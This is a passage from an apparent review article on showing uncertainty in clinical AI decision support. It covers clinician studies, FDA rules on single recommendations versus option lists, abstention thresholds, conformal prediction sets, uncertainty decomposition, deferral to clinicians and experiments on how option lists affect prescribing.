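LaRocco and colleagues planned these four comparisons in advance, and all four remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The result is less striking than it looks, because the average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whom respondents held least responsible every time. Even if respondents blamed a clinician as much as the AI company, they could still hold the organisations more responsible on average. Something like this may have happened in cases that the agent escalated, which LaRocco and colleagues list as an exception to the pattern in the caption to their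 chart of the five parties.

Two other contrasts were exploratory, with no correction for multiple tests:

- When the agent did not escalate, respondents blamed the AI company more if the agent had been highly confident than if its confidence had been low, by 0.29 points (p = 0.004).
- When it did escalate and the clinician agreed, they blamed the clinician less if the agent had been highly confident, by 0.16 points (p < 0.05).

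LaRocco and colleagues infer from the second contrast that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can make a real judgement under acknowledged uncertainty. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that clinicians were willing to accept liability only under those conditions. A difference of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5 is weak evidence for that, and rating an imaginary colleague's responsibility is very different from agreeing to bear legal liability oneself. The written comments suggest the opposite, since liability was the overriding concern. One respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

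LaRocco and colleagues also propose that responsibility for bad outcomes should fall on the clinician who made the final decision when the case was ambiguous, and on the developer when the case was beyond the model's abilities. The survey did not test this, since its four stories varied how confident the agent was but not the reason for its level of confidence.

### What other clinicians ask to see

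Psychologists at a Danish online mental health clinic tried a display that shows both uncertainty about the case and uncertainty in the model. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine people who screen patients there while they used the system on four fictional cases. The model gives a probability for each of four treatments, which are for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. It runs 100 times per patient, each time with a random 5% of the network switched off, and the screen plots the results as one shape per treatment. Each shape's position shows the probability, and its spread shows how much the 100 runs varied. Two shapes at similar probabilities therefore suggest an ambiguous case, and wide shapes suggest that the model's estimates are unreliable.

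The psychologists kept mixing up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", even though the interviewer had defined them, but they could describe both ideas correctly from the plots. One said that the exact probability hardly mattered, but that the team would need to review the case if the shapes overlapped too much. This psychologist saw doubt as a reason to involve colleagues, with the options still in view. The same person had missed the specific phobia in one patient's record and noticed it only because the plot included it, a prompt that a screen with only clinical data would not have given.

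The group also wanted the system to notify them when they should not trust it. They were comfortable using it to send clear cases on to an interview, but one member objected to any automatic rejection of patients. Feedback from five people who already liked AI can show that a display is understandable, but not that it leads to better treatment choices, which Kelly and colleagues did not measure.

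*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports the views of 11 Thai radiologists on the AI systems they use daily, and of 10 AI experts on the systems they develop. The radiologists, who had four years' experience of AI for chest X-rays, most wanted a heatmap, which highlights the suspicious area on the image, and a confidence level for each finding. One cared mainly about the heatmap and only a little about the confidence level. They also asked how the system calculates its confidence, how often it is right, and which findings it handles badly. This last request resembles scenario B, except that they wanted to know the system's weaknesses in advance, not only when a case arrived.

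The comments about tuberculosis came closest to a request for abstention. Radiologists usually need the patient's history to diagnose it, and they warned that a label based on the image alone could mislead. One participant suggested that the system either suppress such ambiguous findings or flag them clearly as uncertain. In LaRocco and colleagues' terms those are opposite choices, but this participant would have accepted either. Many of the radiologists also wanted to read the image before switching on the AI's marks. This would keep the AI from influencing their first look while still letting them see its answer later.

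In emergency and intensive care, clinicians are less willing to trust AI when patients are sicker. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Acute Care*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Three-quarters would trust AI for a stable ward patient, but only 47% for a deteriorating one and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. In interviews with 11 clinicians, 10 preferred an alert that let them opt in to a recommendation over one that made them opt out, and seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the evidence over a short message. The mock alerts differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which feature the clinicians liked.

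Darla and colleagues did not test any display of uncertainty, but one intensive care physician, discussing scenario B, warned unprompted that AI could harm patients from groups with little data because what holds for the majority may not hold for them. The physician was concerned about applying such advice broadly, which does not settle whether the screen should show nothing for those patients or show a warning.

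Clinicians in these studies want to know how sure the system is and where it tends to fail. They support hiding its answer much less consistently, and the strongest evidence of that support comes from a survey whose only other options were a single decision and a list with confidence values.

### How the FDA treats one recommendation and a list

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Since 2016, a law called the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded software that meets four criteria, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

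1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

In September 2022, the FDA took the position that software meets the third criterion if it offers a list of options, ranked or unranked, and fails it if it gives a specific diagnosis, treatment course or treatment plan. Slides for the FDA's *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) show the two kinds of output side by side. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device and may first need FDA clearance or approval.

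The 2022 text, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, gave automation bias as a reason and said the bias is more likely when software provides "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". The user may then accept that output without considering other information. The same worry leads LaRocco and colleagues to oppose showing a preferred option when the model lacks data, but the FDA applied it to single answers in general.

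The agency issued a revised version on January 6, 2026 and replaced it with another on January 29.

| Software output | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or not | Meets criterion 3 | Meets criterion 3 |
| One specific diagnosis or treatment | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
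| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 as a specific output | The same leniency covers some examples, such as long-term heart risk |
| Advice for a time-critical decision | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4 |

The legal term for this leniency is enforcement discretion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Under that interpretation, a single recommendation still makes the software a device, but the agency has chosen not to act in some cases. The revised discussion of the criteria leaves out the comparison between single outputs and lists but keeps the definition of automation bias and the warning that urgency makes it worse.

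One of the FDA's new examples is software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may present several diagnoses, or just one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", so the display can vary with the system's certainty. The FDA's webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), class this example as meeting every criterion except the third.

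Covington points out that the guidance does not define how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". If developers use the model's own probabilities to decide that the alternatives are improbable, an overconfident model will qualify for leniency more often than a well-calibrated one.

The status of confidence values was unclear under the 2022 text. A ranked list of diagnoses met the third criterion, but a risk probability for a specific disease did not, and a summary of competing options with percentages is arguably both. The 2026 discussion of that criterion omits the rule about risk probabilities, so it is easier to argue that such a summary meets the criterion.

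None of the four criteria requires a confidence value or mentions abstention. The FDA comes closest in its advice on the fourth criterion, where it recommends that software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input data for the patient, and that the product's documentation identify groups of patients in whom the algorithm's performance is untested or highly variable. A doctor who had read that documentation might recognise a scenario B patient. LaRocco and colleagues want the system to identify such a patient at the moment of decision, because a clinician cannot judge from average performance whether to believe the answer on the screen.

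The exclusion also applies only to software that advises a professional, so an agent that prescribes on its own cannot use it. An advisory tool for the breathless man might qualify. If it analyses his chest X-ray, it is a device whatever it displays. If it works from the radiologist's written report, a list of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD would meet the third criterion. The FDA's examples include software that lists test and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms. Showing only "pneumonia" would not meet the criterion, and the new leniency should not apply, because a 35% chance of heart failure is far from highly improbable. But if the doctor has to act within minutes, the FDA would treat either version as a device, since she would have no time to check its reasoning.

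## How does a system decide which options to list and when to abstain?

If a model gives probabilities of 45%, 35%, 15% and 5% for the breathless man, the designer still needs a rule for whether to show the doctor one answer, a list or no answer. The oldest such rule weighs the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of giving none. A technique called conformal prediction produces lists known as prediction sets. LaRocco and colleagues propose listing options in ambiguous cases and abstaining when the model lacks data. Their approach also requires the software to identify the cause of the uncertainty, which is much harder.

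### When a blank costs less than a guess

Chow (1957) was designing machines that read printed characters. He assigned a loss to each correct reading, each error and each rejection (a character the machine leaves unread), and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

In the simplest case, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of d. If the model gives its top answer probability p, and p is accurate, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. The system should therefore abstain whenever p is below 1 − d, which is called Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from abstaining.

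Suppose d is 0.2, so that one wrong answer is as bad as five abstentions. The threshold is then 80%. Answering "pneumonia" for the breathless man would have an expected loss of 0.55, compared with 0.2 for abstaining, so the system abstains. If a further test raised the probability of pneumonia to 85%, the expected loss from answering would fall to 0.15 and the system would show the diagnosis.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, a system only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. Poor calibration does harm when it moves a case across that threshold. If a model reports 85% for diagnoses that are right 60% of the time, the system answers with an average loss of 0.4, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.2. Language models are especially prone to this because they tend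 to be overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Missing a disease is often worse than diagnosing one the patient doesn't have. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the thresholds for abstaining when errors have unequal penalties. For the single question of whether the man has pneumonia, let p be the probability that he does. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false diagnosis, 5 for a missed one and 0.2 for abstaining. Answering "yes" has an average penalty of 1 − p, so it is better than abstaining when p is above 80%. Answering "no" has an average penalty of 5p, so it is better than abstaining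 only when p is below 4%.

| Probability of pneumonia | Either error costs 1 | A missed case costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | "No pneumonia" | "No pneumonia" |
| 10% | "No pneumonia" | Abstain |
| 45% | Abstain | Abstain |
| 85% | "Pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" |

The higher penalty for a missed case moves the lower threshold from 20% to 4% and leaves the upper one at 80%. The system therefore abstains more often, and all the additional abstentions are for patients who probably don't have pneumonia. If it had to answer every time, the same penalties would make it diagnose pneumonia whenever the probability was above one in six.

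Doctors have a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities for a physician who suspects a disease. She withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

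The penalty for abstaining, d, is the hardest number to supply. Hu notes that the penalties for errors may be known from the application, but the penalty for rejection generally is not. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* explains that this penalty depends on what happens to the withheld case. It is almost zero if a radiologist would have read the scan anyway, but much higher if abstaining triggers a repeat scan. A single d for the whole hospital is therefore crude, since a case withheld at 3 a.m. may go to the only doctor in the department.

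### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

A designer who can't assign a value to d can look at how the error rate changes as the system lowers its coverage, the share of cases it answers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the two useless extremes: a system that almost always answers but is often wrong, and one that is accurate but hardly ever answers.

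How many errors a system avoids by withholding a given number of answers depends on whether its mistakes are concentrated among its least confident answers. In the brain-tumour study, withholding 1.8% of answers cut the error rate on the rest by 1.16 percentage points, so most of the withheld answers must have been wrong.

Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well their confidence separates correct labels from mistakes. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two models to label images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and also averaged their outputs. The average was not significantly more accurate than the better model. But when the researchers ranked the 917 images from most to least confident, the better model's first mistake came after the top 18.3% of images, and the average's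 came after the top 72.8%.

The average was nonetheless worse calibrated than the single model. Its stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the single model. It also missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single model missed 10. Ranking determines which cases a system should withhold, but if the display shows confidence values for the remaining answers, those values also need to be well calibrated.

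The 72.8% is also fragile because it depends entirely on where the single most confident mistake falls. Albzour and Lam could locate that mistake only because they knew the right answers. Nearly three-quarters of the images also showed abnormal cells, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal.

A model can be more accurate on the cases where it is most confident and still miss many abnormalities among them. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the gut whose resolution differed from that of its training images. The model was right in 68.3% of all cases and in 85.2% of the quarter in which it was most confident. Most of the gain came from normal images. The model found only 61.1% of the abnormalities in that quarter, so a doctor who did not review those cases would have missed almost four in ten of the abnormal ones.

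Someone has to set the threshold for abstaining before the system is used on patients. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with preset thresholds that uses five models, each of which estimates the probability of cancer. If their estimates differ too much, the system sends the image to a radiologist. Otherwise, it suggests no biopsy when the average probability is low, recommends a biopsy when it is high, and sends the image to a radiologist when it is in between.

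In the development dataset, this policy sent 31.1% of images to a radiologist and suggested no biopsy for 14 of 3,574 cancers. However, the thresholds varied widely with the images used to set them. Sadib and colleagues set them five times, on a different 400 images each time, and the probability below which the system would suggest no biopsy ranged from 1% to 38%.

They then applied a fixed version of the policy to 614 images from another dataset. The share sent to a radiologist doubled to 63.0%, roughly as one would hope from a cautious system on unfamiliar images. But only 62.4% of the system's biopsy recommendations were for cancers, down from 95.1%. The second dataset had proportionally fewer cancers, which alone would have lowered the figure to about 83%. The rest of the fall means the abstention rule let through many errors it was supposed to catch.

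### Building a list that contains the answer nine times in ten

Chow's rule yields one answer or none. For a list, the designer also has to decide how far down the ranking to go. A cut-off of 10% might seem reasonable, but nobody would know how often it left out the true diagnosis. Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose a cut-off with a known miss rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out the common version, called split conformal prediction. For a 90% rate and 99 past cases, it works like this:

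1. Set aside 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and whose records played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A patient with pneumonia for whom the model put pneumonia at 70% scores 0.30. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
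4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way, and list those that score 0.85 or less.

Suppose the next patient is a woman who is also short of breath.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| COPD | 0.16 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

If the woman comes from the same population as the 99 earlier patients, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her true diagnosis is on the list. Formally, this guarantee assumes that the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

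This argument holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate. A poor model produces longer lists, and so does a stricter target. Bellotti and Zhao (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* that a 100% target would require the list to contain every possible diagnosis. Because the list doesn't weight the diagnoses, the clinician has to choose among them by her own method, and only experiments with people can show how well clinicians do this.

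### Who falls into the other ten per cent

The 10% of misses may be spread unevenly across patients. Suppose 80 patients have common diseases and 20 have rare ones. If the lists contain the true diagnosis for 76 of the first group and 14 of the second, the overall rate is 90%, but the rate is 95% for patients with common diseases and 70% for those with rare ones.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern in images of seven kinds of skin lesion. Overall, the lists included the correct diagnosis as often as promised, but they did so more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, which is dangerous.

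Even specialists sometimes apply the average rate across patients to a single patient. Bellotti and Zhao write that a patient whose 95% list contains diseases B and D has one or the other with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues compare this kind of misreading to a common mistake about confidence intervals. A patient whose list contains every possible disease is certain to have one of them, so if the average is 95%, the probability must be lower than 95% for some other patients.

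No method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data are distributed. A method can guarantee coverage for each group, but it needs enough past cases from every group. Mehrtens and colleagues doubt that hospitals could collect enough cases of rare conditions, and mention a debate over whether any such data would be better used to improve the model.

The guarantee also fails when the patients change. Mehrtens and colleagues tested a model that detects tumours in tissue slides on slides from other hospitals, and its lists omitted the correct answer more often than the guarantee allowed. The same happened when they kept the hospitals the same but changed the proportion of tumours. Resetting the cut-off with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee, so a hospital that buys such a system should expect to reset the cut-off using its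 own cases.

#### Why a list of one is no safer

A list with one diagnosis looks like the system's most confident output, and some researchers have used conformal prediction as an abstention rule by showing only those lists. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the error rate for questions with two possible answers:

error rate of one-item lists = (overall miss rate − share of empty lists) / share of one-item lists

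Suppose a system lists "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or both for each of 100 patients, and its list includes the correct answer for 90 of them (90% coverage). If it lists both answers for 50 patients, those lists can't be wrong, so all ten errors fall among the 50 patients given a single answer, and 20% of the single answers are wrong. A doctor who saw "90%" next to a single answer would expect only 10% to be wrong.

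Mehrtens and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a system meets its 90% target by listing both answers for 90% of patients and only the wrong answer for the other 10%. All of its one-item lists would then be wrong. In their tests, one-item lists did better than the rest, but they attribute this to the neural network's ordinary confidence, which a designer could use directly. They conclude that conformal prediction is the wrong tool for choosing which answers to show, and recommend a method that picks a confidence threshold to guarantee a chosen accuracy.

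Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues view the approach more favourably. They accept that a designer can't set the error rate of single answers in advance, but she can use the formula to estimate it from the lists alone, before anyone knows the true diagnoses. That makes the approach usable for yes-or-no questions if the screen shows this estimate instead of the 90%.

### Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

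None of these rules accounts for why a prediction is uncertain. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the system abstains because the case is ambiguous or the model can't capture the pattern, from novelty rejection, where it abstains because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. Most diagnostic models learn how findings relate to diseases but not which patients are common, so their probabilities don't reliably show when a patient is novel. A model could give a lung-transplant patient a 95% probability of pneumonia even if it had almost no relevant training data.

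The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions should be similar where the data are plentiful, but they diverge where the data are sparse because chance has more influence there.

Researchers measure this with entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. For a yes-or-no question with probability q, it is

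H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This equals 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when the odds are even. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give the standard decomposition:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement

The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement for epistemic. Here are three pairs of models that estimate the probability of pneumonia.

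| Two models | Average shown | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A screen that showed only the average of two models' predictions would read "pneumonia 50%" both when each model gives 50% and when one gives 100% and the other 0%. In the first case, the models agree that the diagnosis is a toss-up, so a list of options makes sense. In the second, the predictions are certain but contradictory, so at least one model has learned something false about patients like this one. LaRocco and colleagues would have the system list the options in the first case and abstain in the second.

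### Does the split hold up?

The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues suggests that the technical case for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is not established, contrary to what LaRocco and colleagues write. They applied the decomposition to 12 methods on a large collection of everyday photographs, and the rank correlations between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous pictures were also rarer in the collection, but the researchers used a related formula to estimate that this part was at most 0.45. The photographs were not medical images, but if the estimates behaved the same way in a hospital, nearly every case with high aleatoric uncertainty would also show high epistemic uncertainty, and the rule would fail as it does for the transplant patient.

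*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested two common ways of separating the estimates of ambiguity and ignorance and found that neither succeeded. It also describes how strict regularisation, a training choice that keeps a model simple, can cause ignorance to be counted as ambiguity. A doctor would then see a list of options and conclude that the evidence was finely balanced, when in fact the model had learned too little.

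*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that neither entropy measure, nor adding the two together, is suitable for evaluating a prediction's uncertainty. For example, an ensemble whose members' predictions were spread evenly from 0% to 100% would seem to provide no information about the patient, yet its epistemic score would be only about 0.28, while the two models that flatly contradict each other score 1. The score reflects disagreement between models, which is not quite the same as ignorance. It can also miss ignorance altogether, because models trained on the same data may share a blind spot and agree on a wrong answer.

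In the thyroid study, the top probability caught errors better than disagreement did. Sadib and colleagues ranked images by each measure and averaged the error rate over every possible level of coverage. The result was 3.1% for the top probability and 4.5% for disagreement. They kept disagreement as their main measure because it matched their research question, and they call it a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a full separation of the two kinds of uncertainty.

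Measuring novelty separately is more promising. Hendrickx and colleagues describe filters that compare each new case with the training data before the model makes a prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues found that one measure of distance from the training data was unrelated to how ambiguous a picture was, and its correlation with an ordinary model's uncertainty was only 0.15. It was also the best at detecting distorted pictures, but it had been tuned on distortions of the same strength, and its lead disappeared when the distortions were stronger.

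Even a perfect separation of the reasons for uncertainty would reflect only the information the model has. *Measuring Orthogonality* points out that users often have more. A case that blood results and an X-ray leave undecided may be easy for a doctor who can ask whether the patient sleeps propped up on pillows, a common sign of heart failure. For now, a designer who wants to follow LaRocco and colleagues' rule has no reliable way to choose which of its two screens to show. That strengthens the case for showing the list with a warning, which would do less harm if the software misjudged the reason for its uncertainty.

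### When the clinician may be wrong too

Chow's rule applies the same penalty, d, every time the system abstains. But if a doctor decides when the system abstains, the penalty should depend largely on how likely the doctor is to be wrong about that patient. Methods known as "learning to defer" estimate that likelihood from doctors' past decisions.

Suppose a model gives a top probability of 70% for each of two patients. Doctors are right for 90% of patients like the first and 60% of patients like the second. Under Chow's rule with d at 0.2, the model withholds both answers. A system that had learned the doctors' rates would hand over the first patient and answer for the second, because the doctor is more likely than the model to be wrong about the second. If doctors' time is scarce, the designer can add a penalty for each case handed over.

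The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023. It is added to an existing diagnostic model and does not process the images itself. It is trained on past cases, each with the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis, and learns the score ranges in which clinicians have done better than the model. It sends new cases with scores in those ranges to a clinician and uses the model's answer for the rest.

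On stored data from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested. CoDoC is simple because it uses only the score, but this means it treats two patients with the same score alike, even if one has a disease that doctors find easy to recognise.

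CoDoC also learns from clinicians as a group, but a new doctor may have different strengths. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor and colleagues (2024) designed a system that adapts to a new person using a small sample of that person's decisions. One of their tests used skin lesions. In *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) had a language model give the clinician guidance with each case it deferred.

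All these methods rely on records of how clinicians decided in the past. CoDoC's figures, for instance, are valid only if a radiologist reads a deferred mammogram as she would have read it in the ordinary queue. If the deferral itself makes her more suspicious or less careful, the system's estimate of her accuracy will be wrong for the cases it sends her.

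## Does seeing several treatment options change what doctors choose?

In experiments without AI, listing a second drug sometimes made doctors less likely to prescribe and sometimes more likely. Researchers later gave intensive-care doctors two or three AI-suggested treatments and had experts grade the doctors' decisions. The list drew doctors towards the listed treatments but did not help them choose the best one.

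### A second drug, fewer prescriptions

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed a written case to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. The patient had osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain. Half the physicians could refer him for surgery either without starting a new drug or while also starting ibuprofen. The other half had a third option, referring him and starting a similar painkiller (piroxicam, according to The Incidental Economist's *JAMA Forum*). When ibuprofen was the only drug offered, 72% of physicians chose to start it, but when both drugs were offered, only 53% chose to start either one (p < 0.005).

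This result violates a standard axiom of choice called regularity, which holds that adding an option to a menu can't make any of the original options more popular. Suppose 72 of 100 physicians prefer ibuprofen to no drug. If piroxicam is added, some of them may switch to it, but with ibuprofen still available, at least 72 should choose a drug. In the survey, the share who chose no drug rose from 28% to 47%.

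Redelmeier and Shafir attributed this to the difficulty of choosing between two similar drugs, which some doctors avoid by choosing neither. They found similar patterns among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding who should have carotid artery surgery first, and among 41 Ontario legislators deciding whether to close a hospital. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes their caveat that such psychological factors are "often mild".

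Schwartz, Chapman and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of accountability on bias in physician decision making*, found the same effect among family physicians in Iowa, and it was stronger among those who had to defend their decision in writing and agree to discuss it later. This fits the explanation, because a referral alone is easier to defend than a preference for ibuprofen over piroxicam. Doctors often have to justify their decisions in practice, so an anonymous survey may understate the effect.

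An extra option can also change which drug doctors choose. In an experiment by Schwartz and Chapman (1999), adding an inferior third drug shifted physicians' choices between the other two. Suppose drug A relieves pain better and drug B is gentler on the stomach. A third drug that is weaker than B and slightly harsher on the stomach makes B look good by comparison, although it adds no information about A or B. So if an AI system lists three treatments, the third could affect the choice between the first two even if no doctor picks it.

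### Later attempts to repeat the result

Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, sent a similar osteoarthritis case to doctors affiliated with Indiana University's medical centre. Among the 192 who replied, 54.5% prescribed a drug when one was available and 56.0% when two were, so the number of drugs made almost no difference.

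That average may combine two opposite effects. Among doctors who did not supervise medical students, the share who put off a drug decision rose from 33.3% with one drug to 63% with two (p = 0.040). Among supervisors it fell from 49.3% to 37%, a change that could be due to chance. Roswarski and Murray suggest that teaching protects doctors from the bias, but doctors who teach may differ in other ways. And because the researchers examined several characteristics, one p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence.

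In November 2025, Altinger, Maher and colleagues, in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, reported the opposite of the 1995 result. They randomised US primary care physicians to see either one alternative to the current plan or several, and analysed 402 of them. Each physician considered two cases:

- **Hip pain:** an updated version of the 1995 case. The current plan was a surgical referral without a new drug, and the alternative was to add one anti-inflammatory painkiller or a choice of two.
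- **Back pain:** the physician starts to reorder the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory painkiller instead. The alert lists one drug, or else two, three or four.

Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one and 62.1% when they saw two or more (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.09 to 3.30). The increase was larger for back pain, from 30.5% to 56.4%. Only that case tested lists of more than two drugs, and the longer lists brought no further increase: 55.2% chose an alternative with two drugs, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. These groups had fewer than 70 physicians each, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between them.

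The hip case allows a direct comparison with the earlier work.

| Study | Started a drug when offered one | Started a drug when offered two |
|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.8% |

### Why the results differ

Careless answering could explain part of the 2025 result. Physicians who clicked at random would choose an alternative half the time when there was one and two-thirds of the time when there were two, fairly close to the hip-case results. But Altinger and colleagues excluded 49 people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. Random clicking also fits the back-pain case poorly, because it would have raised the share choosing an alternative to 80% with four drugs.

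Doctors' individual preferences might also explain the effect. A doctor who dislikes one painkiller may accept another, so a longer list is more likely to include a drug she would prescribe. Altinger and colleagues drew the drugs at random from a larger set to limit the influence of such preferences, but longer lists still have this advantage. They suggest instead that doctors mentally group the painkillers together, and that several drugs of one type look like a recommendation for that type. The alert in the back-pain case may have strengthened that impression.

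Different instructions may be the main reason the results conflict. Altinger and colleagues asked physicians to assume that every option cost the same and that there was no single right answer, which makes it easy to pick either painkiller. The Iowa physicians who had to defend their choice were the most likely to avoid prescribing a painkiller. If the instructions explain the difference, both results could be right, and a list would discourage treatment mainly when doctors feel they must justify choosing one option over another. No experiment has tested this by varying the instructions.

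The two groups in the 2025 trial also differed in their proportion of women, who made up 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw several. Randomisation would rarely produce a gap this large. The main analysis did not adjust for it, and it is unclear whether the imbalance affected the result.

None of these experiments showed doctors a probability or a confidence value, and none measured whether a decision was correct. Altinger and colleagues conclude that showing doctors several alternatives may improve care, but they designed the cases so that keeping the current plan was also reasonable. Changing the plan was therefore not necessarily an improvement.

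Regularity is also a less suitable standard for AI advice because it assumes that the list of options itself carries no information about the patient. If a system lists two drugs because its estimates for them are close, the length of the list is evidence that the choice is uncertain. A doctor who responds by waiting or ordering another test may be acting sensibly.

### Treatment lists from an AI

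Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, ran an early test with a working AI model. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make treatment decisions from the stored records of four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to change the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians saw no AI advice for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, and a recommendation with a chart of the patient features behind it for the third. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five alternative treatments and showed how often past clinicians had used each one.

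The displays affected clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. Compared with the written recommendation alone, the feature chart raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and of how much it added to their confidence by 1.08 points. The list of alternatives did not significantly raise either rating, and clinicians' confidence in their own choices did not differ significantly between displays. Clinicians rated cases with the list 1.08 points harder than cases without AI. They agreed with the AI about 42% of the time under all three displays, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice.

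Each of those percentages comes from only 24 decisions. The list always came last, so practice or fatigue could have affected its ratings. Full agreement also misses much of the AI's influence, because half of the clinicians "negotiated", for example by accepting the advice on fluids and rejecting the advice on vasopressors. One gave up a plan to start vasopressors after seeing on the list that few past clinicians had done so. The study had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it can't show whether such changes helped.

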